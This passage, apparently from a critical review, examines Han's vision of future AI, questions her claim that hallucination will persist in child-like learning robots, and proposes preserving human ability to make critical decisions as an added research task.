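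Hallucination is the problem that fits Han's vision of future AI least well. She says it will persist however AI evolves, because it arises from training data, model design and the way models produce answers. But those are features of today's language models, and the robots in her final stage learn as a child does, without enormous collections of data. Her argument therefore gives little reason to expect them to hallucinate.

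The vision may still have helped Han decide what to emphasise, and she is right that a field can get stuck on its immediate problems. But the list would be the same without the vision, so it isn't evidence that reasoning from the distant future works. The tasks on the list need to be justified by present evidence, and most of them can be.

Her imagined society implies a task that she leaves out and that could be added to the list as a sixth item: keeping people able to make critical decisions. She wants the society's care robots to work mostly on their own but hand those decisions to a human. This works only if some people can still make them after generations of leaving routine decisions to robots.
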